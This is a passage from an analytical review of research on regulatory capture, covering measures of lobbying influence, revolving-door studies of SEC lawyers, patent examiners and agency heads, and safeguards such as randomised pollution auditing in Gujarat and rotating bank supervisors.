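The choice of measure matters a great deal here. A firm whose ideal is the default can't score above zero, and more than a third of the business lobbyists were in that position. The main finding still holds when they are excluded. But at the median, the default was 0, business wanted 27, citizen groups wanted 100, and the outcome was 50. By the formula, citizen groups gained 50 and business only 4, yet the law ended up closer to what business wanted than to what citizen groups did. *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*,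 a later book by the same scholars, argues that business is no more influential there than other interests, which is a safer claim.

### Words, citations and substance

Measures of success in rulemaking can mislead too. The passage-matching method could raise a commenter's score when an agency quotes the commenter's argument in the preamble only to reject it. Changing a threshold from $10 billion to $50 billion might be worth a fortune but barely affect the score.

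Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, showed how serious this kind of error can be. They used a language model to break the EPA's draft rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or an emissions limit, and to match 70,075 comments to them. Other software then classified how each obligation had changed, based on the similarity of the wording. Of 116 obligations that had drawn many comments, the software classified 58 as mere editing. Fan and Yao read the same obligations without seeing the software's classifications and found only 15 that would leave firms' behaviour unchanged.

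An agency can cite a comment without being persuaded by it. According to Fan and Yao, a study by Love of 854 federal rules found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no responsive change to the text. This may explain why two studies of the SEC described by Carpenter and colleagues contradict each other. Ban and You found that the SEC was more likely to name organisations that spent more on lobbying, whereas Rashin found that a commenter's resources made no apparent difference to whether it got the changes it wanted.

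Fan and Yao's own results suggest that comments of any kind matter less than most researchers in this field assume. Commenters addressed fewer than 6 per cent of the 12,243 obligations in the draft rules. The EPA revised 69 per cent of those that at least five commenters addressed, and 51.5 per cent of the rest. Within any one rulemaking, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the revised obligations had received no comments, so White House review, lawsuits or the agency's own reconsideration may have led to most of the changes.

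The data are missing many comments, however. More than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, and organisations often submit theirs that way. Fan and Yao's sample includes just 1,634 comments recovered from attachments. An industry's lawyers may have submitted a long memorandum on some of the obligations that seemed to attract no comment.

### Persuasion and pressure

Even a perfect measure of influence would not measure capture. Susan Webb Yackee tries to connect the two in *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2013), her chapter in Carpenter and Moss's volume. She defines capture as control of an agency's decisions by an outside group, and treats influence as necessary but not sufficient for control. If truckers win some changes and state highway departments win others that the truckers opposed, both groups have influence, but neither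 controls the agency's decisions.

According to Wallach, she applied her test of heavy participation and consistent influence to Department of Transportation rules from 2002 to 2005 and concluded that business had captured the process.

Wallach is right that she can't tell pressure from persuasion, and the same problem affects nearly every study of this kind. Suppose the truckers in the earlier example had shown that brakes hardly wear in 60 days. The agency would have moved the interval from 30 days to 60. It might have made the same change because it feared a lawsuit, because a senator had called, or because the truckers' lobbyist was a former colleague. In each case, the researcher would have the same draft, comments and final rule.

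Reading the comments helps a little in separating information from threats. Libgober and Rashin, in work that Fan and Yao cite, hand-coded comments on important financial rules and found that most gave information and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. But a large bank doesn't need to state that it can sue. The evidence that sophisticated comments succeed is ambiguous because these comments can also carry an unstated threat. In the Dodd-Frank data, each additional legal citation was associated with about 14 more words in the final document, while ten additional technical terms were associated with about one more word. A legal citation may persuade an official that the draft misreads the statute, but it is also a sign that the commenter has lawyers ready to argue the point in court.

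Another approach is to test whether interest groups' influence varies with something that shouldn't affect the quality of their arguments. Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups, and found that the groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Since congressional attention doesn't make an argument more or less sound, this suggests that something besides the arguments affected the rules. However, the rules that Congress watches may differ from the others in ways that also affect how persuasive the comments are.

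### Attention and timing

The European data show a similar effect of attention. The average success scores, on a scale from −100 to 100, were:

| | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists far apart | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Lobbyists closer together | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| European Parliament has an equal say | −2.6 | 30.8 |
| Parliament is mostly just consulted | 23.6 | 14.1 |

Business did better when there was less conflict and when governments decided with little involvement from Parliament. The overall average for business implies that its score of 23.6 rests on very few cases, so the exact figure should be given little weight. Almost all the proposals in the sample had appeared in at least two of five major newspapers, so the results probably understate the strength of business on obscure proposals.

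American rules are often obscure. The White House budget office reviews many of them before they take effect, and lobbyists can ask it for changes. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 reviewed rules. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, three of whom worked on the study of 98 issues, also think that business can get what it wants when nobody opposes it, or when its opponents lack the resources to contest every issue. A world enforcer would make many technical decisions that few outsiders could follow, so the discouraging results on obscure rules may be a better guide to it than the encouraging results on publicised laws.

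Timing matters as much as attention. Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker used a language model to code more than 65,000 letters about 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024 (*Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog). Firms agreed with the SEC's draft 64 per cent of the time, and small investors 39 per cent. On the same question, firms were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average letter writer to agree with the draft. For provisions that the SEC went on to adopt, their advantage was only 1.2 points. Small investors mostly got their way when the SEC dropped a provision.

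Someone who studied only the changes between the draft and final rule would therefore conclude that firms had little influence over the SEC, though they may have exerted most of their influence before the draft appeared. Firms that met SEC officials were about 7 percentage points more likely to agree with the draft. About 15 per cent of firms' responses came from respondents who had met officials, compared with 1 per cent of small investors' responses. Still, the SEC may have met these firms because it needed their expertise, and Downing and colleagues don't claim to have proved capture.

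Comment files don't record rules that an agency never proposed. Suppose an agency considers ten rules that an industry dislikes, and the industry quietly persuades it to abandon six. The agency proposes the other four, and the industry defeats one. In the public record, the industry lost on three rules out of four, but it got its way on seven of the original ten.

In *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*, Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen find that business often loses in Europe. The first objection they list is that business may control the European Commission's agenda. They answered in 2015 that the Commission often proposed laws that business flatly opposed, which would be unlikely if business had such control. That is good evidence against complete control, but it doesn't show how many other proposals business stopped.

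## Studies of regulators' careers

An official who hopes to work for a company has a reason to favor it, but draft rules and public comments can't reveal this motive. Economists have looked for it by comparing what officials did in government with where they worked before or afterwards, using payrolls, court records and lawyers' directories.

The movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates, known as the revolving door, is most common at the top. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, studied the people who headed 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. About 69 per cent had worked in the private sector before taking the job, and 64 per cent went there afterwards. Such moves are less common lower down. *Foot Out the Door* covers more than 15,000 officials from the George W. Bush and Obama administrations and identifies 692 who became lobbyists,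 about 6.5 per cent of those who left government. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Eckstein, Granov and Shillo report that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executives of S&P 500 companies had previously worked in government, but only 128 had moved within the same sector.

### Two rival predictions

Capture theory predicts that officials who want industry jobs will go easy on firms. A government lawyer might drop a charge to please the law firm on the other side, or spend time befriending agency staff whom a future employer would want to reach.

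The economists Che and Salant made the opposite case in 1995. If firms hire former officials for their expertise, ambitious officials will try to become experts, which should make them better regulators. Because employers can't observe ability directly, officials may also enforce the rules harder to show theirs.

Which prediction holds should depend on what employers pay for and who can see the official's work. If an agency lawyer's toughness annoys one law firm but impresses twenty others that might hire her, it helps her career. If the annoyed firm is her only likely employer, or nobody else hears about the case, she does better by being lenient.

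Both predictions are hard to test because the job comes after the behaviour. If lenient officials get industry jobs, firms may be repaying favours or just hiring people who already share their views. If tough officials get the jobs, they may have been the ablest people in the agency and would have been tough anyway.

### Evidence that job prospects make officials tougher

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from a study of trial lawyers at the SEC. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), deHaan, Koh and colleagues traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31 per cent had left for private law firms and 58 per cent were still at the SEC. They measured how tough enforcement was by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether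 the SEC charged the company's chief executive. They ignored who won because 93 per cent of the cases were settled, and a settlement can mean that either the SEC or the defendant gave up.

Lawyers who later joined law firms were about as tough as their colleagues, except that they collected more when a case produced any damages. The differences were clearer for those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Lawyers whose new firm had defended two of the cases in the sample had brought in 28 per cent more in damages than those whose new firm had defended one. Their cases were also 6.8 per cent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 per cent more likely to name the chief executive. If specialist firms were rewarding leniency with jobs, the lawyers they hired should have been less tough.

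There were exceptions. The link between joining a specialist firm and criminal proceedings was weaker for lawyers based in Washington, who had better access to senior officials. The SEC collected less when the defence firms employed more of its former lawyers. Lawyers in their last year at the agency were less likely to charge a chief executive, but this difference disappeared in a comparison of 15 departing lawyers with their own earlier records.

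A larger gap in the study, which deHaan and colleagues acknowledge, is that they could see only the cases the SEC filed. A lawyer might favour a firm by letting an investigation lapse, and the SEC doesn't publish the investigations it drops. As an indirect check, the researchers looked at scandals so prominent that the SEC could hardly have ignored them, where any leniency would have had to show up later in the case. They found none, but this is weak evidence about obscure cases.

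Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, questioned how the study measured career incentives and oversight, and judged its limitations "too great to allow for meaningful conclusions". That seems too harsh. The results are decent evidence that departing lawyers weren't generally lenient with defendants once the SEC had sued. They are much weaker evidence that the revolving door made anyone tougher, because able lawyers may both win more and get better job offers, and the researchers controlled for ability only crudely, through elite law degrees and experience. The employers are also unusual, because a firm that defends companies against the SEC gets more business when the SEC is aggressive, and so has less reason than its clients to want a timid regulator.

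Research on bank supervisors points in the same direction. According to *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao 2023), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of banking regulators and found more movement between government and the private sector when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, we would expect them to hire fewer regulators at such times. But a bank under pressure needs people who understand the rules, however strict they were as regulators. The finding is therefore better evidence of what banks wanted from the people they hired than of how supervisors behaved in the hope of being hired.

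The largest differences appear among the heads of agencies. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that heads who worked in the private sector both before and after their term enforced more strictly and issued more rules than other heads. In the 2024 draft, the agencies they led brought 53 per cent more enforcement actions a year, and the sums involved were 486 per cent higher. The second figure is hard to trust because one enormous settlement can dominate an agency's total for a year, and big cases take so long that a head may collect a penalty for work that a predecessor began.

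This strictness may not be public-spirited either. The heads who moved between sectors were 45 to 60 per cent more likely to oversee rules of above-average complexity, measured by length and the number of requirements and conditions. Duchin and Wang suggest that regulators may be building "bureaucratic capital", meaning knowledge and connections that help firms deal with complicated regulation. A head who makes the rules harder to follow increases demand for her own advice, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones.

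### Evidence that job prospects make officials more lenient

Patent examiners provide the cleanest test of leniency because the US Patent and Trademark Office assigns applications to them almost at random, so an examiner can't pick the strongest applications from a favourite firm. Many examiners leave for law firms, where they help inventors obtain patents. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

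Examiners who left for these firms had granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to their future employers, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. These figures imply a normal grant rate of about 68 per cent, so out of 100 applications a future employer would get 76 to 80 patents and another firm would get 68.

A firm might have hired an examiner because it liked her decisions, even if she never sought the job. To address this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other firms near the one that eventually hired her. Someone who wants to live in a particular city has a reason to please several employers there, and the examiners were lenient to these nearby firms too. According to the revised abstract of *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, the effect was also strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners. An examiner's honest opinion of an invention seems unlikely to depend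 on the job market.

The patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited those granted to future employers 21 to 27 per cent less often. The extra grants can't explain all of this. They made up at most 15 per cent of the patents these firms received, so even if nobody had ever cited them, average citations would have fallen by at most 15 per cent. The firms' applications may have differed in other ways, or the examiners may have been less demanding about patents they would have granted anyway. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that nothing in their results implies explicit collusion. They also don't recommend banning examiners from taking jobs at these firms, because the prospect of such jobs may attract talented examiners.

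Kalmenovitz and colleagues found a way to observe officials' career motives while they are still in office. US law bars senior officials from contacting their old agency on anyone else's behalf, and from working for foreign entities, for one year after they leave. It defines seniority by basic pay, with a threshold of $172,400 in 2021. An official who might want to lobby her agency right after leaving therefore has a reason to keep her pay just below the threshold.

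The researchers obtained almost 22 million payroll records, one per employee per year from 2004 to 2021. For each of 166 agencies, they estimated how salaries would have been distributed without the threshold, allowing for the usual clusters at the top of each pay grade. In 33 agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, significantly more people than expected earned just under the threshold. The other 133, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration, showed no significant excess.

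This is convincing evidence that some officials protect their career prospects. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed clustering. SEC staff were exempt from the ban until 2014, and clustering appeared there only after the exemption ended. Employees who earned just under the threshold had received more promotions and larger bonuses than comparable colleagues, so poor performance doesn't explain why they were there. They were also more likely to leave government and, after leaving, about twice as likely to become lobbyists, though fewer than one in 200 did.

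Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same behaviour among congressional staff after a 2007 law set a similar salary threshold. According to PoliSciData, the staff who stayed below it also brought in more revenue at the start of their lobbying careers.

A simple formula gives the most that a rational official would sacrifice to avoid the ban:

share of potential salary given up = λθτ / (r − μ)

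Here λ is the yearly chance of an outside offer, θ is the value of private work relative to government work, τ is the share of future private earnings that the ban would cost, r is the discount rate and μ is the growth rate of pay. If λ is 10 per cent, θ is 1.5, τ is 4 per cent (one year's pay out of 25), r is 10 per cent and μ is 4 per cent, the official would give up as much as 10 per cent of her salary to avoid the ban. The researchers could see from the payroll how much people gave up, so they could use the formula in reverse to estimate how much outside jobs tempt officials.

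At the 33 agencies, the average sacrifice was about $6,400 a year. Kalmenovitz and colleagues describe this as 7.4 per cent of the average salary, but the people making the sacrifice earned much more than average, and for them it was less than 4 per cent. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also report that 49 per cent of these agencies' personnel respond to revolving-door incentives, but that figure comes from the narrow band of salaries just above the threshold, where about half of the expected employees were missing. In their data on individual careers, only 4.3 per cent of employees at these agencies were ever within $5,000 below the threshold. The estimates for single agencies are also very imprecise. At the Internal Revenue Service, for example, the estimated share is 33 per cent, with a standard error of 48 percentage points.

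### Did these officials go easy on firms?

Officials who hold down their own salaries harm nobody else, so it matters more whether they were also lenient. As evidence that they were, Kalmenovitz and colleagues report that the 33 agencies had 15 per cent fewer paperwork rules than the others, and that companies spent fewer hours complying with their rules. But this comparison has no controls, and some agencies have more to regulate than others. The Federal Maritime Commission would probably need fewer forms than the Environmental Protection Agency even if its staff had no interest in other jobs.

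The end of the SEC's exemption in 2014 allows a better test. From then on, enforcement attorneys paid just above the threshold faced the ban, while those just below it didn't. If hopes of an outside job encourage leniency, the attorneys above the threshold should have become stricter relative to those below. Their chance of filing at least one enforcement action in a year did rise relative to the other group's, by 35 percentage points, which is about as large as the average chance.

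The paper describes this as an increase in enforcement by the attorneys above the threshold, but in the simplest version of its analysis, those attorneys filed cases about as often as before, while the chance that those below filed a case fell by 40 percentage points. This could still be capture, if attorneys who wanted to keep open the option of leaving became more lenient. But the groups also changed. The share of these attorneys who were below the threshold rose from 64 to 94 per cent, so only a few dozen annual records remain for attorneys above it after 2014. Those who stayed above it may have had no interest in leaving, or may have been unusually keen prosecutors. The test supports the leniency prediction, but it probably overstates the effect because the group above the threshold is so small and self-selected.

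### Simulated changes to the ban

Kalmenovitz and colleagues then built a model to predict what other policies would do. In the model, leniency makes an official more valuable to private employers but carries a risk of getting caught. The average results, compared with the present one-year ban, are:

| Policy | Change in leniency | Change in the supply of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year ban | −0.5% | −0.13% |
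| No ban | +1.7% | +0.18% |
| Leniency costs officials twice as much | −50% | −4.1% |

A longer ban achieves little because officials can avoid it by earning slightly less, which keeps them under the salary threshold. The model predicts 0.4 per cent more leniency at the SEC, since officials who give up salary this way have more reason to secure a well-paid next job. In ProMarket, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao describe the third policy as doubling the chance that a lenient regulator is caught and reprimanded. They suggest that such monitoring may work better than a ban but would deter some recruits.

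The 50 per cent figure follows almost entirely from the model's assumptions, so it is a weaker argument for monitoring than it sounds. In the model, the benefit of leniency rises roughly in proportion to the amount of it, while the cost rises with its square. Doubling the cost therefore always halves the best amount of leniency, which is why the result is close to 50 per cent at every agency. The model also assumes that employers reward leniency, which is the point in dispute. The finding that a ban with a sharp salary threshold is easy to avoid is more credible, because the payroll data show people avoiding it.

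### Old ties

Industry can also influence an agency through the people the agency hires from industry. In *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, Toynbee describes a 2026 study, conducted with Kubic and Silva, of SEC accountants who review companies' financial statements. Reviewers who had once worked for an accounting firm were less likely to catch errors in statements that firm had audited. These reviewers had no financial stake in the outcome, and the bias faded as they spent more years at the SEC.

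This is close to cultural capture, though loyalty may not be the whole explanation. Someone who trained at Deloitte may have learned to overlook the same things as Deloitte's auditors, and that habit would fade with time too. Limits on the jobs officials take after leaving would address neither cause. A simpler remedy would be to assign new reviewers to companies that their old firm didn't audit.

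A background in industry doesn't always have this effect. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC trial lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who hadn't, though their sample for this comparison was small. Agency heads who had worked in the private sector issued more rules than those who hadn't.

Former officials might also help their new employers by lobbying old colleagues. Dwidar and Thomas, in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, tested this with 1,849 comments that 50 interest groups sent to federal agencies between 2000 and 2016. They measured success by how much of a comment's wording appeared in the final rule. Groups that employed more former officials did no better, whether those officials came from Congress, the White House or the agencies themselves. Dwidar and Thomas had predicted the opposite. Baumgartner's team, in its study of 98 lobbying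 issues, had found that employing a former official was among the most consistent signs of success.

The result is less reassuring than it seems. Of the 749 lobbyists in the data, 418 had worked for the federal government, but only 49 had come from federal agencies, too few to reveal a modest effect. Dwidar and Thomas also suggest that a former official may be most useful before the agency publishes a draft, by finding out what it is planning and talking to the people writing it. Their method couldn't detect influence at that stage.

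Former officials in Japan seem to bring companies tangible benefits. Incerti (2025) concludes that firms want officials who can deliver such benefits, and that ministries direct benefits in ways that protect their civil servants' later careers. High-ranking officials from the elite economic ministries are the most likely to join companies and generate returns for them, according to the published version, *How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door* (2026). If a ministry directs benefits this way as a matter of policy, punishing individual officials for leniency would not solve the problem.

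### Why the results differ

Two of these studies examined SEC enforcement lawyers and came to opposite conclusions, so differences between agencies can't fully explain the conflicting results. The two studies also measured different things. deHaan and colleagues measured how hard lawyers pushed after the SEC had sued, when opposing lawyers and the press were watching. Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured how many cases lawyers filed, and hardly anyone outside the agency notices a case that a lawyer didn't file. The same lawyer could fight hard in public and let other matters drop. But after 2014 the gap between the two groups of attorneys was much larger for contested cases than for settled ones, which doesn't fit this explanation because a contested case shows off a lawyer's skill better.

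The effect of career incentives also depends on the official's task. A trial lawyer displays skill by beating an opponent. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a patent examiner can display it while granting the patent, much as an academic referee can identify every flaw in a paper and still recommend it. Leniency does little harm to the examiner's reputation, and the firm that benefits may have a job to offer. Seniority probably discourages leniency, because the head of an agency has a public record that many potential employers can judge, and going easy on one company would please only that company.

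These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them against one another. Kalmenovitz worked on both the payroll study, which mostly supports capture, and the study of agency heads, which mostly doesn't. The two studies' findings are consistent if junior and senior officials face different incentives.

### How much leniency

The patent results give the best idea of how much job prospects can bias decisions. Out of every 100 applications from a future employer, an examiner who worked entirely for that firm would grant all 100, and a fair one would grant about 68. The examiners actually granted between 76 and 80, so their bias was between a quarter and a little over a third of the largest possible. That is serious, especially for a rival who has to work around a patent that shouldn't exist, but the examiners still refused at least 20 of every 100 applications from the firms that would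 later hire them.

The effect was also limited to part of the examiners' work, because most applications came from firms that weren't going to hire them. The evidence from the SEC is less precise, but it also indicates that officials kept bringing cases. None of these studies found regulators who had stopped enforcing the rules against the industry they hoped to join. The studies therefore don't support the claim that capture is complete, though they do suggest that careers influence officials.

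However, a study of several hundred lawyers could find no leniency on average even if one of them had ignored an enormous fraud. deHaan and colleagues cite a 2011 report by a watchdog group, the Project on Government Oversight, which identified cases where the revolving door appeared to have weakened the SEC's oversight, including Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme. An inspector for a world enforcement authority might well work more like a patent examiner than a trial lawyer, making technical judgements in private about the few organisations that could later employ her.

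## Tests of safeguards against capture

The pessimistic view of a world enforcer depends on capture being incurable as well as common. The evidence that safeguards can reduce capture is uneven. A randomised trial in India tested one set of safeguards, and the rules of American bank supervision provide a natural experiment on another. The evidence for newspapers, consumer advocates, courts and White House review consists mostly of case studies and arguments.

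### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by ordering highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. But it let each plant choose and pay its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

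The scheme's safeguards did not work well. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while visiting a typical textile plant three times and testing the samples properly would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

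Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the board at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed the rules there:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
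3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Toward the end of the trial, the researchers also made surprise checks at some of these plants, so they could compare auditors' reports with real emissions under both sets of rules. For particulates, the soot and dust that leave a boiler's chimney, the share of readings that fell just below the legal limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it) was:

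| | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the particulate limit, but the repeat checks found 59 per cent of readings above it. Duflo and colleagues considered whether a captured board might have set the limit at a level that plants could just meet, which would also produce a cluster of readings below it. If it had, the repeat readings would have clustered there too, but they didn't, so the auditors were making numbers up.

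Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors, because the same firms reported more truthfully where lying was no longer profitable.

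Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose only from about 57 to 60 per cent, which could easily be chance. The average also depends partly on a few extreme readings. Capping these shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

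The board's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants responded. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where the reading was above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Dependence on the board to act on reports is also the main limit on what the trial can tell us about capture. The trial reduced the plants' hold over their auditors, but the regulator was a willing partner, and a captured one could ignore honest reports.

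The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that the parts depend on each other, and their figures support this. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees more than the old one, but doing the work properly added about 26,000 to an auditor's costs, and an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still skipped the tests. In the second year, the highest and lowest fees differed by 17,500 rupees, which was less than an auditor could save by cheating, so auditors probably also feared losing future work. The accuracy bonus seems to have helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began, though that comparison wasn't randomised.

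Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the package's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They warn that two years may be too short to judge it, because the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which supported the trial, the board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012, but getting the High Court's permission took three years. The board introduced the first two changes in 2015, but in 2019 it still wasn't repeating measurements at the plants. No official gave a reason, though 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked money or staff, or that the existing auditors may have had some influence. Without repeat checks, a plant can still pay its randomly chosen auditor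 for a good report.

Two other Indian states considered similar schemes, but neither adopted one. The national government has since included random assignment of auditors in its 2025 rules for environmental audits, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. However, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

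### Two supervisors for one bank

In 1999 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that dividing an industry's oversight among several regulators makes capture harder. Each regulator has less information and so less freedom to misuse it, and corrupt deals become more expensive. Suppose hiding a violation is worth 100 to a firm, and an official would keep quiet for 60. If only one official knows, the firm can pay him and still gain 40. If two officials can each expose the violation, the firm would have to pay 120, so it does better to obey the law.

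American banking offers a partial test. A state-chartered bank answers to both its state's banking department and a federal regulator, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining most of the smaller banks in good condition, with an examination every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5. The turns follow a schedule, so the bank can't pick the friendlier examiner, and neither examiner should systematically find the bank in worse shape.

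*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly undid this by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners probably have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans and more capital when federal examiners were in charge, which suggests that these examiners were making them deal with problems.

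The leniency seems to have done harm. States with a wider gap between the two sets of ratings had more bank failures and more banks that could not repay the government aid they received in the financial crisis. These comparisons between states are less reliable than the ratings themselves, because a weak local economy could cause both leniency and failures. But individual banks with a wider gap were also more likely to get into severe trouble later.

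Whether capture caused the leniency is less clear. In the 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of the differences between states to capture by industry. The 2013 version puts more weight on shortages of money and skilled staff, and on concern for the local economy, since state examiners were most lenient where unemployment was high. It finds no evidence that state examiners were hoping for jobs at banks. An examiner who is lenient with a bank to protect its borrowers' businesses is responding to a local interest, though the bank would also want that leniency.

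State examiners were much more lenient than federal examiners, even though they knew that federal examiners would soon look at the same bank. The two had supervised these banks at the same time before they began taking turns, and Agarwal and colleagues found that taking turns made supervision more lenient overall. They conclude that sharing oversight can weaken the stricter regulator's control, especially in hard times.

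This doesn't refute Laffont and Martimort, because their argument is about corrupt deals and the bank study found no sign of those. But it suggests that a second regulator's value depends on what each regulator can do alone. Suppose two regulators each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious problem, and their mistakes are independent. If either can order the bank to fix it, the problem survives only when both miss it, which happens 9 per cent of the time. If both have to agree, it survives 51 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent under a single regulator. In the rotation, the lenient regulator could raise a rating that the strict one had lowered, so the arrangement had some of the weakness of requiring both to agree.

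Letting either regulator act alone also makes needless orders more likely. If each would wrongly order a remedy at a sound bank 10 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, the bank would face a needless order 19 per cent of the time.

McCarty's work on complex industries suggests the objection that dividing a regulator also divides its experts. The bank study gives this some support, since the state departments with fewer resources were more lenient. McCarty would give an agency's experts training and careers that depend less on the industry. This would also help a divided system, because a second regulator is only useful if it can understand what it regulates.

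### Newspapers, advocates, courts and the White House

Moss and Carpenter think many American agencies already have "surprisingly strong immune systems" against capture, but they infer this partly from how few cases of capture have been proven. Comparing similar decisions with and without a given safeguard, as the Gujarat trial did, would give better evidence.

The research on newspapers comes closest to testing a safeguard. Alexander Dyck, Moss and Luigi Zingales studied how lawmakers voted in the Progressive Era, in the early twentieth century. In Moss and Carpenter's summary, lawmakers were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns after a muckraking article on the issue appeared. Muckraking addresses the voter ignorance that Stigler described. No reader would spend a month investigating the meat industry to save a few dollars, but a magazine can pay one reporter to do it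 and sell the story to a million readers. A lawmaker who sides with the industry has more to lose once those readers know what the reporter found.

The timing makes this evidence harder to interpret, because editors like to publish on subjects that already anger people, and that anger might have moved the lawmakers without the coverage. The same problem affects a study by Moss and Mary Oey of three laws that passed after shocking news stories. One was Superfund, the 1980 law on cleaning up toxic waste, which Congress passed over the chemical industry's vehement objections after national coverage of the contamination at Love Canal.

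The press also favors stories that people want to read, and a sick child makes a better story than a change to a bank's capital ratio. Business already does best on obscure issues, so newspapers are least likely to help where help is most needed. Attention also fades, as it does after mining disasters, and a newspaper may be reluctant to offend a large advertiser.

Consumer advocates can keep watching after press coverage ends. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz examined programmes that give consumers a formal role in regulation, either through a public office that represents them or through independent groups with a recognised place in the process. Such programmes could reduce the organising problem that Olson described, because someone has the job of taking part even when no individual consumer would bother. Schwarcz thinks they work best when the representatives share a clear purpose and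 have expertise and legitimacy. The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull is more optimistic. He argues from case studies that diffuse groups such as consumers organise far more easily than Olson's theory implies, and that their legitimacy makes them influential.

But consumers disagree. Some patients want a drug approved quickly and others want more tests, so an advocate for "patients" has to choose between them. Firms can also cultivate advocates, as they may do with the charities they fund. A consumer office with public funding avoids that danger, but a hostile government can cut its budget.

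Federal judges serve for life and hear cases from every industry, so no single industry has much to offer them. They can strike down an agency decision that lacks a sound basis in logic or evidence without proof that anyone captured the agency. The law professor Elizabeth Magill wants to expand judicial review for these reasons, though she acknowledges that it usually starts only after a rule is in place, and only if someone with the legal right to sue does so.

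A more serious difficulty is that industry can sue too, as the makers of lead additives and the cigarette companies did. Both challenges raised real legal questions, so judges weren't necessarily favouring industry. But a safeguard that requires agencies to justify every step is more useful to those who can afford to challenge each one in court. This safeguard probably works better against rules that favour industry than against an agency that quietly fails to enforce the law.

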